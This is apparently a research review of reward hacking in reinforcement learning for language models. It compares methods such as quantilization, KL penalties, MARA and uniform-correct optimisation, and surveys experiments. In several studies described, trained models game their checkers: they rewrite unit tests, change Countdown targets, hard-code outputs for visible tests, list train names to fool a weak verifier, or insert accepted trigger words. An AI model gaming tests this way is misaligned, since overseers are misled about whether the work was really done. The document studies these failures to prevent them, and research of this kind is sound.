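A large enough reward can always outweigh the KL penalty, so the penalty puts no fixed cap below 100 per cent on an exploit's share. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, which sets such a cap in advance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score. The quantilizer ranks possible actions by their expected score, keeps the top fraction q of what the reference policy would do, and picks from that fraction at random.

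*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines quantilization exactly. The method divides the reference probability of each output above the cut-off by q, gives the remaining probability to the output at the cut-off, and gives none to outputs below it. No output can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference distribution.

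When the exploit scores 1.0 and the good solutions score 0.9, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives the exploit a share of 0.01/0.1, or 10 per cent. This is close to its share under the KL penalty at β = 0.05. If the exploit scores 2.0 instead, its share rises to almost 100 per cent under the KL penalty but stays at 10 per cent under the quantilizer. The quantilizer no longer protects against the exploit at q = 0.01, because the top 1 per cent consists entirely of the exploit.

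If all three accepted strategies score 1, the exploit's share depends on how the quantilizer breaks ties. Carey's definition allows any order. With q = 0.1, the exploit's share is 10 per cent if it comes first and zero if it comes last. Breaking ties in proportion to reference probabilities would keep its share at 1.5 per cent.

The limit on each output's probability also limits the average harm. If the hidden harm from an output is never negative, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains that the quantilizer earns the highest proxy reward of any strategy that never raises an output's probability above 1/q times its probability under the reference policy.

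This limit holds even if the designer doesn't recognise the exploit, which is an advantage over methods that depend on a better checker. However, it helps only if the exploit is rare under the reference policy, and it limits discoveries too. A brilliant solution that the reference policy would find once in 10,000 attempts can appear in at most 0.1 per cent of attempts at q = 0.1. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limits can multiply when a system quantilizes each step separately. After ten steps at q = 0.1, a particular sequence could be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy, which is too weak a limit to be useful.

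Carey treats the true reward as the proxy reward plus an unknown remainder, and assumes that the demonstrations lose at most k on average through that remainder. If the proxy can only overestimate the true reward, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. In the example with equal rewards, each exploit loses 1 and nothing else loses reward, so k = 0.01 and the guaranteed average true reward at q = 0.1 is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the proxy can underestimate the true reward but not greatly overestimate it, Carey shows that either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

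Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One rewarded a car for being far to the right when it was supposed to reach a finish line. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, which taught an optimising agent to fall over. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were trained to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations and earned more true reward than the optimising agent in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from a limited sample of demonstrations and imitated it only approximately, and that the theory ignores both sources of error.

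### Why common settings favour one mode

Quantilization limits how far training can raise the probability of any one output. Most recent work on language models focuses on the opposite risk, that training leaves too few strategies. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective is often at fault rather than the optimisation, because the best policy under common settings has only one mode. They call a policy multimodal if it gives every high-reward output a high probability.

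The odds formula explains two ways this fails. If two outputs start equally likely but differ slightly in reward, a small β makes the one with the higher reward dominate. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. If two outputs have equal rewards but different starting probabilities, the rarer one never catches up, however small β is. In the example, the common good solution stays 15 times as frequent as the rare one.

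When two outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, they are equally likely at one value of β, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in log reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two high-reward modes, one with a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, the other with a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. By this formula, the preference should switch at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the trained policy's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the example with a leading exploit, the exploit overtakes the common good solution when β falls below 0.1/ln 60, or about 0.024.

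Reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't protect the good solutions from an exploit that earns a higher reward. Forward KL pushes a policy to cover every mode when it measures distance to a target, but it works differently as a penalty. The best policy becomes β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards still keep their starting odds, so the exploit's share stays at 1.5 per cent when its reward only matches that of the good solutions. When its reward is higher by 0.1, its share is 68 per cent at β = 0.05 and 94 per cent at β = 0.01, although the same β isn't equally strict under the two penalties.

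An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, does change the odds between equally rewarded outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus with weight η raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η) before the reward takes effect. If η = β, this takes their square roots, and the shares in the equal-reward example become 72.1 per cent for the common solution, 18.6 per cent for the rare one and 9.3 per cent for the exploit. The rare solution's share triples, but the exploit's grows sixfold because it started out rarer.

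### MARA gives every accepted output the same probability

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a more direct correction, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The program picks an anchor z, the output with the highest reference probability among those whose reward is at least some threshold τ. It then replaces the reward of every output y above the threshold with

r(z) + β (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)),

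and leaves the other rewards alone. The rarer an accepted output was, the larger its bonus. In the formula for the best policy, this bonus exactly cancels the output's reference probability, so all outputs above the threshold end up equally likely.

| Strategy | Reference probability | MARA reward at β = 0.05 | Share of accepted outputs with ordinary rewards | Share with MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
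| Common good solution | 60% | 1.000 | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Rare good solution | 4% | 1.135 | 6.2% | 33.3% |
| Exploit | 1% | 1.205 | 1.5% | 33.3% |

MARA makes the rare good solution about five times as common as it would otherwise be, and the exploit more than twenty times as common. The exploit gets the largest bonus because the reference policy hardly ever used it.

MARA can also reduce an exploit's share. If the exploit scores 1.0 and the two good solutions score 0.9, ordinary training at β = 0.01 gives the exploit 99.7 per cent of the accepted set. With a threshold of 0.9, MARA gives all three strategies the same final weight, which reduces the exploit's share to a third. With a threshold of 0.95, however, only the exploit qualifies, so it keeps its 99.7 per cent. For tasks without a fixed pass mark, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at a high percentile of the rewards in each batch,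 which could exclude good solutions if exploits scored highest.

In their simplest experiment, they asked a language model to produce either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL-regularised training, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to produce. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers about equally often and still learned the required format.

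A second experiment trained a small chat model on creative questions, using one reward model for training and another for testing. The test score was 1.32 with GRPO, 1.45 with MARA and a reverse KL penalty, and 1.60 with MARA and a forward KL penalty, each with a standard error of about 0.1. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 with GRPO, 4.14 with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward penalty, but a measure of difference in meaning did not improve. Because the test reward model was not used in training, the higher scores are mild evidence that MARA did more than spread the model over different ways to exploit the training reward model. But two reward models can share a weakness, so a person would have to read the answers to be more certain.

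In the third experiment, a model designed candidate drug molecules and was rewarded for a combination of simulated binding strength and ease of synthesis. In one task, MARA found 1,796 distinct molecules that met the stricter of two score thresholds, while the standard method found 1,614. In the other task, MARA found 1,235 and the standard method found 1,098. The results varied considerably between runs. The same scoring functions supplied the reward and determined these counts, so a molecule that scored well because of an error in the binding simulation would still count as a discovery.

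### Does the target or the divergence cause the loss of variety?

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, agree with GX-Chen and colleagues about the best policy but explain the loss of variety differently. They take the filtered model as their explicit target. KL-regularised training minimises the reverse KL divergence to something close to this target, and they argue that a real model therefore settles on part of it and neglects the rest. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a single bell curve settled on one peak, while a distribution that can take any shape matched all of them, which supports the earlier point that a flexible enough model can match every mode.

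So the disagreement depends on how close a language model gets to the best policy. Dymetman, who co-wrote the paper by Kruszewski and colleagues, gives a small example in which falling slightly short matters a lot. The checker accepts three of five possible outputs, to which the filtered model assigns probabilities of 20, 44 and 36 per cent. One imperfect policy keeps these proportions but fails 7 per cent of the time. Another fails only 2 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent on the third output. For β below about 0.064, the training objective is higher for the second policy, even though its mix is much further from the filtered model's. If the third output were an exploit, it would make up 90 per cent of the second policy's accepted outputs, compared with 36 per cent of the filtered model's.

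In the four-strategy example, the objective only weakly separates policies that always pass. At β = 0.05 with equal rewards, a policy that uses only the common good solution scores 0.004 below the optimum, and one that drops only the exploit and keeps the two good solutions in proportion scores 0.0008 below. The theoretical result that the exploit share stays constant therefore depends on very small differences in the objective, which a little noise or an unhelpful starting point could outweigh.

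In Kruszewski and colleagues' method, the setting α shifts the training objective gradually from forward KL (α near 0) to reverse KL (α near 1). Before adjustments, an accepted output gets a push that grows with (p/π)^(1 − α), where p is its target probability, taken from the filtered model, and π is its current probability. If the rare good solution and the exploit have both fallen to a tenth of their target probabilities, p/π is 10 for each, so both get the same push back towards their targets.

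The tests used proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Low values of α gave the best coverage of all the methods compared, meaning that at least one of 256 attempts succeeded on more theorems. High values made a single attempt more likely to succeed. Lean is a favourable case for restoring everything the checker accepts, because a proof that passes is very likely to be valid. With a weak checker, matching the filtered model this closely would preserve the exploits in it.

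### A target that is uniform over correct outputs

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, remove the KL penalty towards the starting model altogether and specify a different ideal. Their objective is

ln Z − τ KL(u‖q),

where Z is now the probability that the policy passes, q is the policy's distribution over accepted outputs, u is the uniform distribution over them, and τ controls the strength of the second term. The first term is highest when the policy always passes, and the second when all accepted outputs are equally likely. Only one policy achieves both, so it is the unique optimum for every τ above zero. In the four-strategy example it gives each accepted strategy a third, as MARA does.

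In each round, the program divides a fixed amount of encouragement among the n accepted attempts. Attempt i gets the fraction

wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ vᵢ/Σⱼ vⱼ,

where vᵢ is inversely proportional to the attempt's current probability. Suppose that six attempts pass, four with the common solution, one with the rare solution and one with the exploit. At τ = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, the rare solution gets 1.3 times as much encouragement as one common attempt, and the exploit gets 2.1 times as much.

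Lochab and colleagues justify the uniform target partly by its robustness. If a change makes any s of the m accepted outputs stop working, the uniform policy still succeeds with probability at least 1 − s/m, and no policy can guarantee more. This is a good argument when every accepted output is legitimate, but fixing the checker flaw behind an exploit also makes an accepted output stop working. After that fix, the uniform policy loses a third of its successes, while the filtered model loses 1.5 per cent. If the common solution stops working instead, the uniform policy again loses a third and the filtered model loses 92 per cent.

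A simulation with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, compared uniform-correct optimisation with GRPO. GRPO concentrated on one correct output in every run, even when all three were equally likely at first and the one it settled on was arbitrary. Uniform-correct optimisation kept the three nearly equally likely and almost never produced a wrong output. An ordinary entropy bonus also kept the correct outputs varied, but it made wrong ones more frequent because it rewards randomness across all outputs.

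The larger tests used three language models, trained on 10,000 mathematics problems and measured on five benchmarks. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@64 is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, uniform-correct | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, uniform-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
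| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The averages improved consistently at 64 attempts, though the smallest model did slightly worse on single attempts. The largest single gain over GRPO was on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, where Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 43 to 57 per cent, or four more problems out of 30. Accepted solutions also shared fewer equations with each other.

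However, these scores came from the same kind of check that supplied the reward. *Wrong the Same Way* lists accepting correct final answers with invalid reasoning as a known failure of such checks. An attempt that reached the right number by a lucky guess would raise pass@64, and its unusual equations would raise the measured variety. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened often, but neither measure could detect it.

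### Shares follow the number of outputs

A strategy normally includes many outputs, such as the same proof in different words, and these methods treat those outputs differently. When rewards are equal, KL-regularised training leaves the odds between accepted outputs unchanged, so each strategy keeps its share of their total probability, however many outputs it contains. MARA and uniform-correct optimisation make accepted outputs equally likely, so each strategy's share is proportional to the number of outputs it contains.

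Suppose the common solution has 1,000 acceptable versions, the rare one 50 and the exploit 10. The uniform policy gives the exploit 10/1,060, or 0.9 per cent, which is less than its original 1.5 per cent. If the exploit instead has 5,000 versions, its share is 5,000/6,050, or 83 per cent. Some exploits do have many versions. For example, a program that rewrites the tests meant to check it can contain almost anything else and still pass, whereas a legitimate program has to solve the problem.

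When Lochab and colleagues analyse why variety collapses, they avoid this difficulty by treating each output as a cluster of solutions with the same reasoning. But their training weights use the probabilities of individual answers. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so long answers usually have much lower probabilities than short ones. Taken literally, the weights would favour long answers as well as unusual reasoning.

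### Rewarding rare strategies instead of rare outputs

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Uniqueness-Aware RL, which equalises strategies directly. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and a larger language model from the same family groups them by their main idea, ignoring differences in wording or algebra. For a quadratic equation, factoring and using the quadratic formula would go in separate groups, but two ways of writing out the formula would go in the same group.

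As in GRPO, each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. Hu and colleagues multiply the advantage by 1/f^α, where f is the number of attempts that use the same idea and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose that the eight attempts include four common solutions, one rare solution, one exploit and two failures whose strategies no other attempt uses. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each accepted attempt an advantage of 0.58. At α = 1, each common solution keeps a quarter of this, 0.14, while the rare solution and the exploit each keep all of it, so each accepted strategy gets the same total advantage. At α = 0.5, the rare solution and the exploit each get twice the advantage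 of a single common solution, instead of four times.

This removes any advantage an exploit could gain from having many versions, provided that the judge puts them all in one group. The exploit's starting probability still matters, because it has to appear among the eight attempts before training can reinforce it. At the original frequencies, at least one exploit appears in 8 per cent of groups of eight, compared with 28 per cent for the rare good solution. If both come to appear regularly, the weighting helps them equally. Hu and colleagues do not derive a final distribution, so there is no exact share to compare with the one-third share under MARA.

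The grouping also includes failed attempts, which could put difficult strategies at a disadvantage. If the two failures had been attempts at the common solution, its group would have six members, and the exploit would get six times the weight of each common success. An exploit that always passes has no failures to enlarge its group and reduce its weight.

Hu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, physics and medicine. They report success rates at particular numbers of attempts, and a summary score that averages the rates over every number of attempts up to a limit. With Qwen2.5-7B and a limit of 64, their method raised this score from GRPO's 0.116 to 0.160 on AIME problems, and from 0.112 to 0.138 on mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The gains in physics (0.228 to 0.236) and medicine (0.560 to 0.564)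 were much smaller. On Qwen3-8B, the method also scored slightly higher than two other techniques for preserving variety.

A separate test gives better evidence about legitimate alternatives. Hu and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 hard AIME problems, grouped them into distinct methods, and checked by hand how many of them appeared among the model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of five methods to all five. A lucky guess counted only if its reasoning matched a known method, so exploits were unlikely to inflate the result. But an original solution that no person had published would not count either. And because the comparison was with the starting model, the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weighting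 and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may group solutions wrongly and that the method measures rarity only within one problem's attempts. An exploit that works on thousands of problems could therefore appear once in each group of eight attempts and count as rare every time. The judge reads the full reasoning and might be able to recognise such an exploit, but it is instructed only to identify which attempts share an idea, not to assess whether the idea is legitimate.

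## What happens to exploits in training experiments

At the theoretical optimum, an exploit that scores no better than an honest solution keeps its starting share of accepted answers. Practical training doesn't reach that optimum. In experiments that tracked a known exploit, its final share ranged from a fifth of its starting value to about 98 per cent of accepted answers.

### The missing comparison

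No published experiment appears to have included a known exploit among the successes, trained one model with a single-mode reference and another with a multimodal one, and compared the exploit shares. Hu and colleagues, Lochab and colleagues, and GX-Chen and colleagues changed how training treats different kinds of success, but their checks included no known exploit. Other researchers have counted exploits, but they used ordinary rewards that don't distinguish between kinds of success.

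The counting experiments show what happens to an exploit when successes aren't grouped. Measuring the effect of grouping requires this baseline, because if an exploit already takes over under an ordinary reward, grouping can't make the problem much worse. The experiments can't show whether a reward like SRPO's, which gives partial credit for resembling an accepted exploit, would help a rare exploit spread.

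### From 1 per cent of the examples to most of the answers

Countdown is a number game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a programming task with two files. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other holds the test that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can edit the test as well as fill in the blank.

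In one problem, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. One trained model wrote that it had searched without finding a valid answer, then changed the test to accept any answer. One valid answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10. Another model left the test alone and changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer is right for the original numbers and target. Here the true reward is exact and easy to calculate, and Khalifa and colleagues used it only for measurement.

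The researchers collected about 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's model o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is a common way to prepare training data. About 1.2 per cent of these (fewer than 200) were exploits, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The filtered answers are an accepted set in the sense used here, although the models learned by imitating them, not from a reward for resembling them.

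Eight models then practised the game with GRPO and the proxy reward. Without prior imitation, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test, and the other six got better at the game itself. When the models imitated the filtered answers first, they still began practice with almost no exploits, but several were exploiting the test within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached exploit rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training and more than 96 per cent in the final evaluation.

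Llama 3.1 8B's exploit rate stayed near zero, even though it was trained to imitate the same answers and trained with the same reward. The rates for two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20 per cent. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that earlier training explains the difference, but they did not test this.

Imitation could have changed the models in other ways, so the rise alone doesn't show that the 1.2 per cent caused it. In a control run, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imitated the same data without the exploits, and its exploit rate stayed near zero throughout practice, which settles the question for that model.

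A few examples can matter so much because a reward can strengthen an exploit only after it appears in training. If a model exploited the test only once in a million attempts, the exploit would probably never appear in these runs, which had at most 160,000 attempts each.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the proportion of exploits in a fixed set of 2,000 examples, using three models of about 3 billion parameters.

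| Model | 5% exploits | 10% or 20% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 80% | about 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

The cells show the exploit rate at which each model levelled off. The proportion of exploits seems to matter more than their number. After training on the set of 2,000, of which 5 per cent (100) were exploits, Llama 3.2 3B exploited the test about 80 per cent of the time. After training on the larger set, which had more exploits but a smaller proportion of them, it did so less than 20 per cent of the time. The smaller set also gave the model much less practice at honest answers, which may partly explain the higher rate.

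### One exploit displaces honest solving

The models did not settle into a stable mix of exploits and honest solutions. As exploits spread, the true reward stopped rising in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and it fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up exploiting the test in 96.3 per cent of cases. In the control run without exploits, the same model solved about 78 per cent of problems, so the exploit had replaced honest solutions the model could find.

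This is consistent with the rule that equal rewards preserve the exploit share, because the rule describes a policy that has already moved its probability onto the particular expressions that pass for each problem. A real model has to search for an expression and may fail, whereas rewriting the test always works. The exploit strategy therefore gets an average reward of about 1, and honest solving gets about 0.78. This gap of about 0.22 is more than twice the 0.1 gap that gave the exploit almost all the probability in the four-strategy example at β = 0.01.

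Each model also settled on one kind of exploit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, rewrote the test in nearly every exploit. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned from the reward alone, changed the target in every exploit and sometimes the numbers as well. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the imitated examples taught a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison involves only two models, which also differ in size.

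Exploiting carried over to other tasks, where it took a different form. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that the models had not trained on. They showed the models some of the tests and had another language model judge which passing solutions were exploits. The exploit share rose from 3 per cent before any training to 38 per cent afterwards in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4 to 41 per cent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One program was supposed to find the largest number below n that divides n. It always returned 1, which is correct for the two visible test cases, 3 and 7, because both are prime. The judge agreed with people on 75 to 96 per cent of solutions, depending on the model, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the rises are large. Grouping solutions by resemblance would be unlikely to put a rewritten test together with a program that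 returns 1, even though the same training encouraged both.

### A wrong answer that many problems accept

Rewriting the test works on every Countdown problem, whereas a special case written for one faulty test works on only one problem. Li and colleagues studied this difference in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer.

The task has 64 multiplication problems, with both numbers between 2 and 9. The model, a neural network with about 102,000 parameters, answers each with one of the 100 strings from 00 to 99. The checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. The universality of a wrong answer is the fraction of problems that accept it. At the lowest universality, 1/64, the answer 11 might pass only for 7 × 8, and each of the other problems would accept a different wrong answer. At a universality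 of 1, the answer 11 passes for all 64 problems. The checker makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so an audit that only counted mistakes would not distinguish them.

It matters whether an exploit works on every problem, because training on any problem changes the same parameters. When the grader accepts 11 for 7 × 8, training makes 11 more likely on that problem and usually on others too. When the grader rejects 11 for 3 × 4, training makes 11 less likely on both problems. Training compares each reward with the average, so the strength of each push depends on the pass rate V. An accepted answer gets a push of 1 − V and a rejected one gets −V.

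Suppose that the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every problem and that all problems influence one another equally. If the universality is u, the net push is approximately proportional to

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

At a pass rate of 0.5, a wrong answer accepted on three quarters of the problems gets a net push of +0.25, and one accepted on a quarter gets −0.25. Once the pass rate reaches 0.9, the more widely accepted answer gets −0.15. An exploit can therefore grow early in training and shrink later. An exploit is pushed down on some problems unless it works on all of them.

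The general formula replaces u with a weighted fraction, in which each problem counts in proportion to how often the model gives the wrong answer there and how strongly that problem affects the one in question. A wrong answer that few problems accept can still become more common if the model tends to give it on those problems. However, the formula omits a part of other problems' influence that is about as large as the part it covers. Its sign matched that of the exact influence in 93 per cent of averages over problems, but in only 70 per cent of individual cases.

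Before reinforcement learning, the model answered correctly 44.1 per cent of the time and had an average exploit share of 0.128. Li and colleagues then trained it for 400 steps, with ten random seeds per condition. When the reward accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, the exploit share fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97.4 per cent. When the reward accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the exploit share averaged 0.160 and accuracy reached 84.0 per cent.

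The fall in the exploit share is well supported, but the average rose with the universal exploit only because of a single run. The ten final shares for that exploit ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and their median was 0.11, below the starting value. Training with GRPO, which samples eight attempts per problem instead of using exact probabilities, gave a much clearer result. The exploit share fell by 0.103 at the lowest universality and rose by 0.663 at the highest. It began to rise rather than fall at a universality of about 0.27.

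To check that the shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network and trained it on that problem alone. The exploit share then hardly depended on universality. Even when every problem accepted the same wrong answer, the share fell by 0.090, and accuracy was 95.9 per cent.

Another control kept the starting model fixed and changed only the checker. The starting model gave the same wrong answer about equally often on all problems, including those where the checker rejected it. Sharing then suppressed the exploit at every universality below 1. The exploit did not survive even when the checker accepted it on half the problems, because training on the other half kept making the answer less likely as the pass rate rose.

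### Learning rate and the KL penalty

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. The table shows the change in the exploit share at each rate except one, where training broke down.

| Training method | Learning rate | Each problem accepts its own wrong answer | All accept the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
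| Exact probabilities | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, eight attempts | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO, eight attempts | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO, eight attempts | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |

In every row, the universal exploit ends with a higher share than the exploits that work on a single problem. Whether an exploit gains or loses share during training also depends on the learning rate. The smallest rate suppressed even the universal exploit on average, while a rate of 0.01 with exact probabilities amplified even the single-problem exploits.

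A developer couldn't have used the proxy reward to identify the safe rate. With exact probabilities and the universal exploit, rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 all ended with a rounded proxy reward of 1.000, while the exploit share rose by 0.03, 0.60 and 0.87 respectively. Li and colleagues report the smallest of these rises because they always choose the smallest rate whose proxy reward is within 0.001 of the best. This rule produces their modest headline figure of 0.160.

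A KL penalty pulled the policy back towards its starting mix, as the optimum formula predicts. When each exploit worked on a single problem, the exploit share fell by 0.104 without the penalty and did not change with a penalty of β = 0.3. The penalty also reduced accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. It helps only if the starting mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

These results come from a very small model with two-character answers. A shared exploit here is one identical string, whereas rewriting a test is a method that can take many forms. Li and colleagues also planted the exploits by making them 3 per cent of the model's initial training examples. The experiments show that shared parameters can raise or lower an exploit's share, but they are weak evidence of how strong this effect is in a large language model.

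### Does training inherit exploits or amplify them?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning generally amplifies exploits. Some think it does, while others think a trained model inherits the exploits of the model it started from and that checker errors do little further damage. They disagree partly because studies use "error" to mean different things.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied random checker errors mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. They subtracted the probability that the checker passes a wrong answer from the probability that it passes a correct one. In their model, wrong answers die out whenever this difference is positive, and errors affect only how long that takes. In their experiments with a language model that wrote Python programs, the trend reversed when the difference crossed zero, as predicted.

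Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random verifier errors on another set of Python problems, MBPP. With probability p, they inverted every test result for a group of attempts. This multiplies the average training signal by 1 − 2p, so at p = 0.2 the signal keeps its direction and 60 per cent of its strength. For error rates up to 20 per cent, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0 per cent reached without errors, although at 20 per cent the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

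We can learn little about exploits from either result. When errors are random, the same wrong program may pass once and fail the next time, so no exploit reliably earns a reward. Plesner and colleagues state that their random errors do not represent lasting blind spots in a checker. The analysis by Rad and colleagues uses an average error rate, which can be low even when an exploit exists. If correct answers pass 90 per cent of the time and wrong ones 10 per cent on average, the difference is +0.8, and the theory predicts that wrong answers will disappear. But one rare kind of wrong answer may pass every time, more often than correct answers do.

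*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence for inheritance, because the errors it studied were persistent and nobody had planted them. MBPP comes with about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang published a plan for the comparison, then trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward for some copies and the extended tests for others.

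With the original tests, 14.5 per cent of rewarded programs failed the extended tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference within the margin of error. The two versions ended 0.20 percentage points apart on problems that neither had trained on. Zhang also sampled the model before training. Among programs that passed the original tests, it already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs at least as often as it did after training. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests stayed flat in a second model and fell slightly in a third, and it did not grow when Zhang doubled their training time.

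These wrong programs are unlike the exploits in Countdown-Code. Zhang examined all 2,821 and found that just under half were really wrong, while most of the rest had failed because of faults in the extended tests or the set-up. The wrong ones looked like honest attempts with mistakes. The 55 programs with the most common kind of error all differed from one another. A method that groups successes by similarity would have trouble isolating them, because each probably looks more like a correct solution than like the other wrong ones.

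### Experiments in which exploits grew

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles about trains. The model sees a set of trains, some going east and some west, and has to find a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak checker tests only whether the answer gives every listed train the right direction, so a model can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one. A stricter checker renames the trains before applying the rule, so a list of the old names fails.

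Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with each checker. A gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept widening under the weak checker, but stayed near zero under the strict one. The same trick appeared in finished models that had learned from checker rewards, including the GPT-5 family, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. The models used it more on harder puzzles, giving 40 such answers in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones across all the models tested.

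In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added persistent errors to a checker for long sums. In some runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The effect on accuracy depended on the behaviour that came with the word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off below its normal peak. When the word was "python", the models wrote code and made up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

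The number of errors a checker made at the start poorly predicted how much harm it did. In one comparison, checkers accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. A checker that accepted them on only one side of the right answer did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker initially made fewer mistakes.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for growth that includes the exploit's current share, q. Let s_H be the average direction in which the parameters would have to move to make exploits more likely, and let s_G and s_N be the corresponding directions for correct answers and rejected ones. Without a KL penalty, and with very small, exact steps, the exploit share grows when

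(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. It can also be negative, which works against exploits. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so it favours an exploit more as the exploit becomes more common. For example, if the first term is −0.3 and |s_H − s_G|² is 1, the exploit's share grows only once it is above 30 per cent. All these quantities change during training, so the condition applies only to a given moment in a run.

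In a simulation, accuracy rose throughout when the starting exploit share was 10 per cent, rose and then fell when it was 30 per cent, and fell throughout when it was 50 per cent. Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a checker that tested only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it always passed. The model started with roughly equal numbers of correct answers and exploits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of its answers and 2.2 per cent were correct, so about 98 per cent of the accepted answers were exploits.

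### Does universality explain the disagreement?

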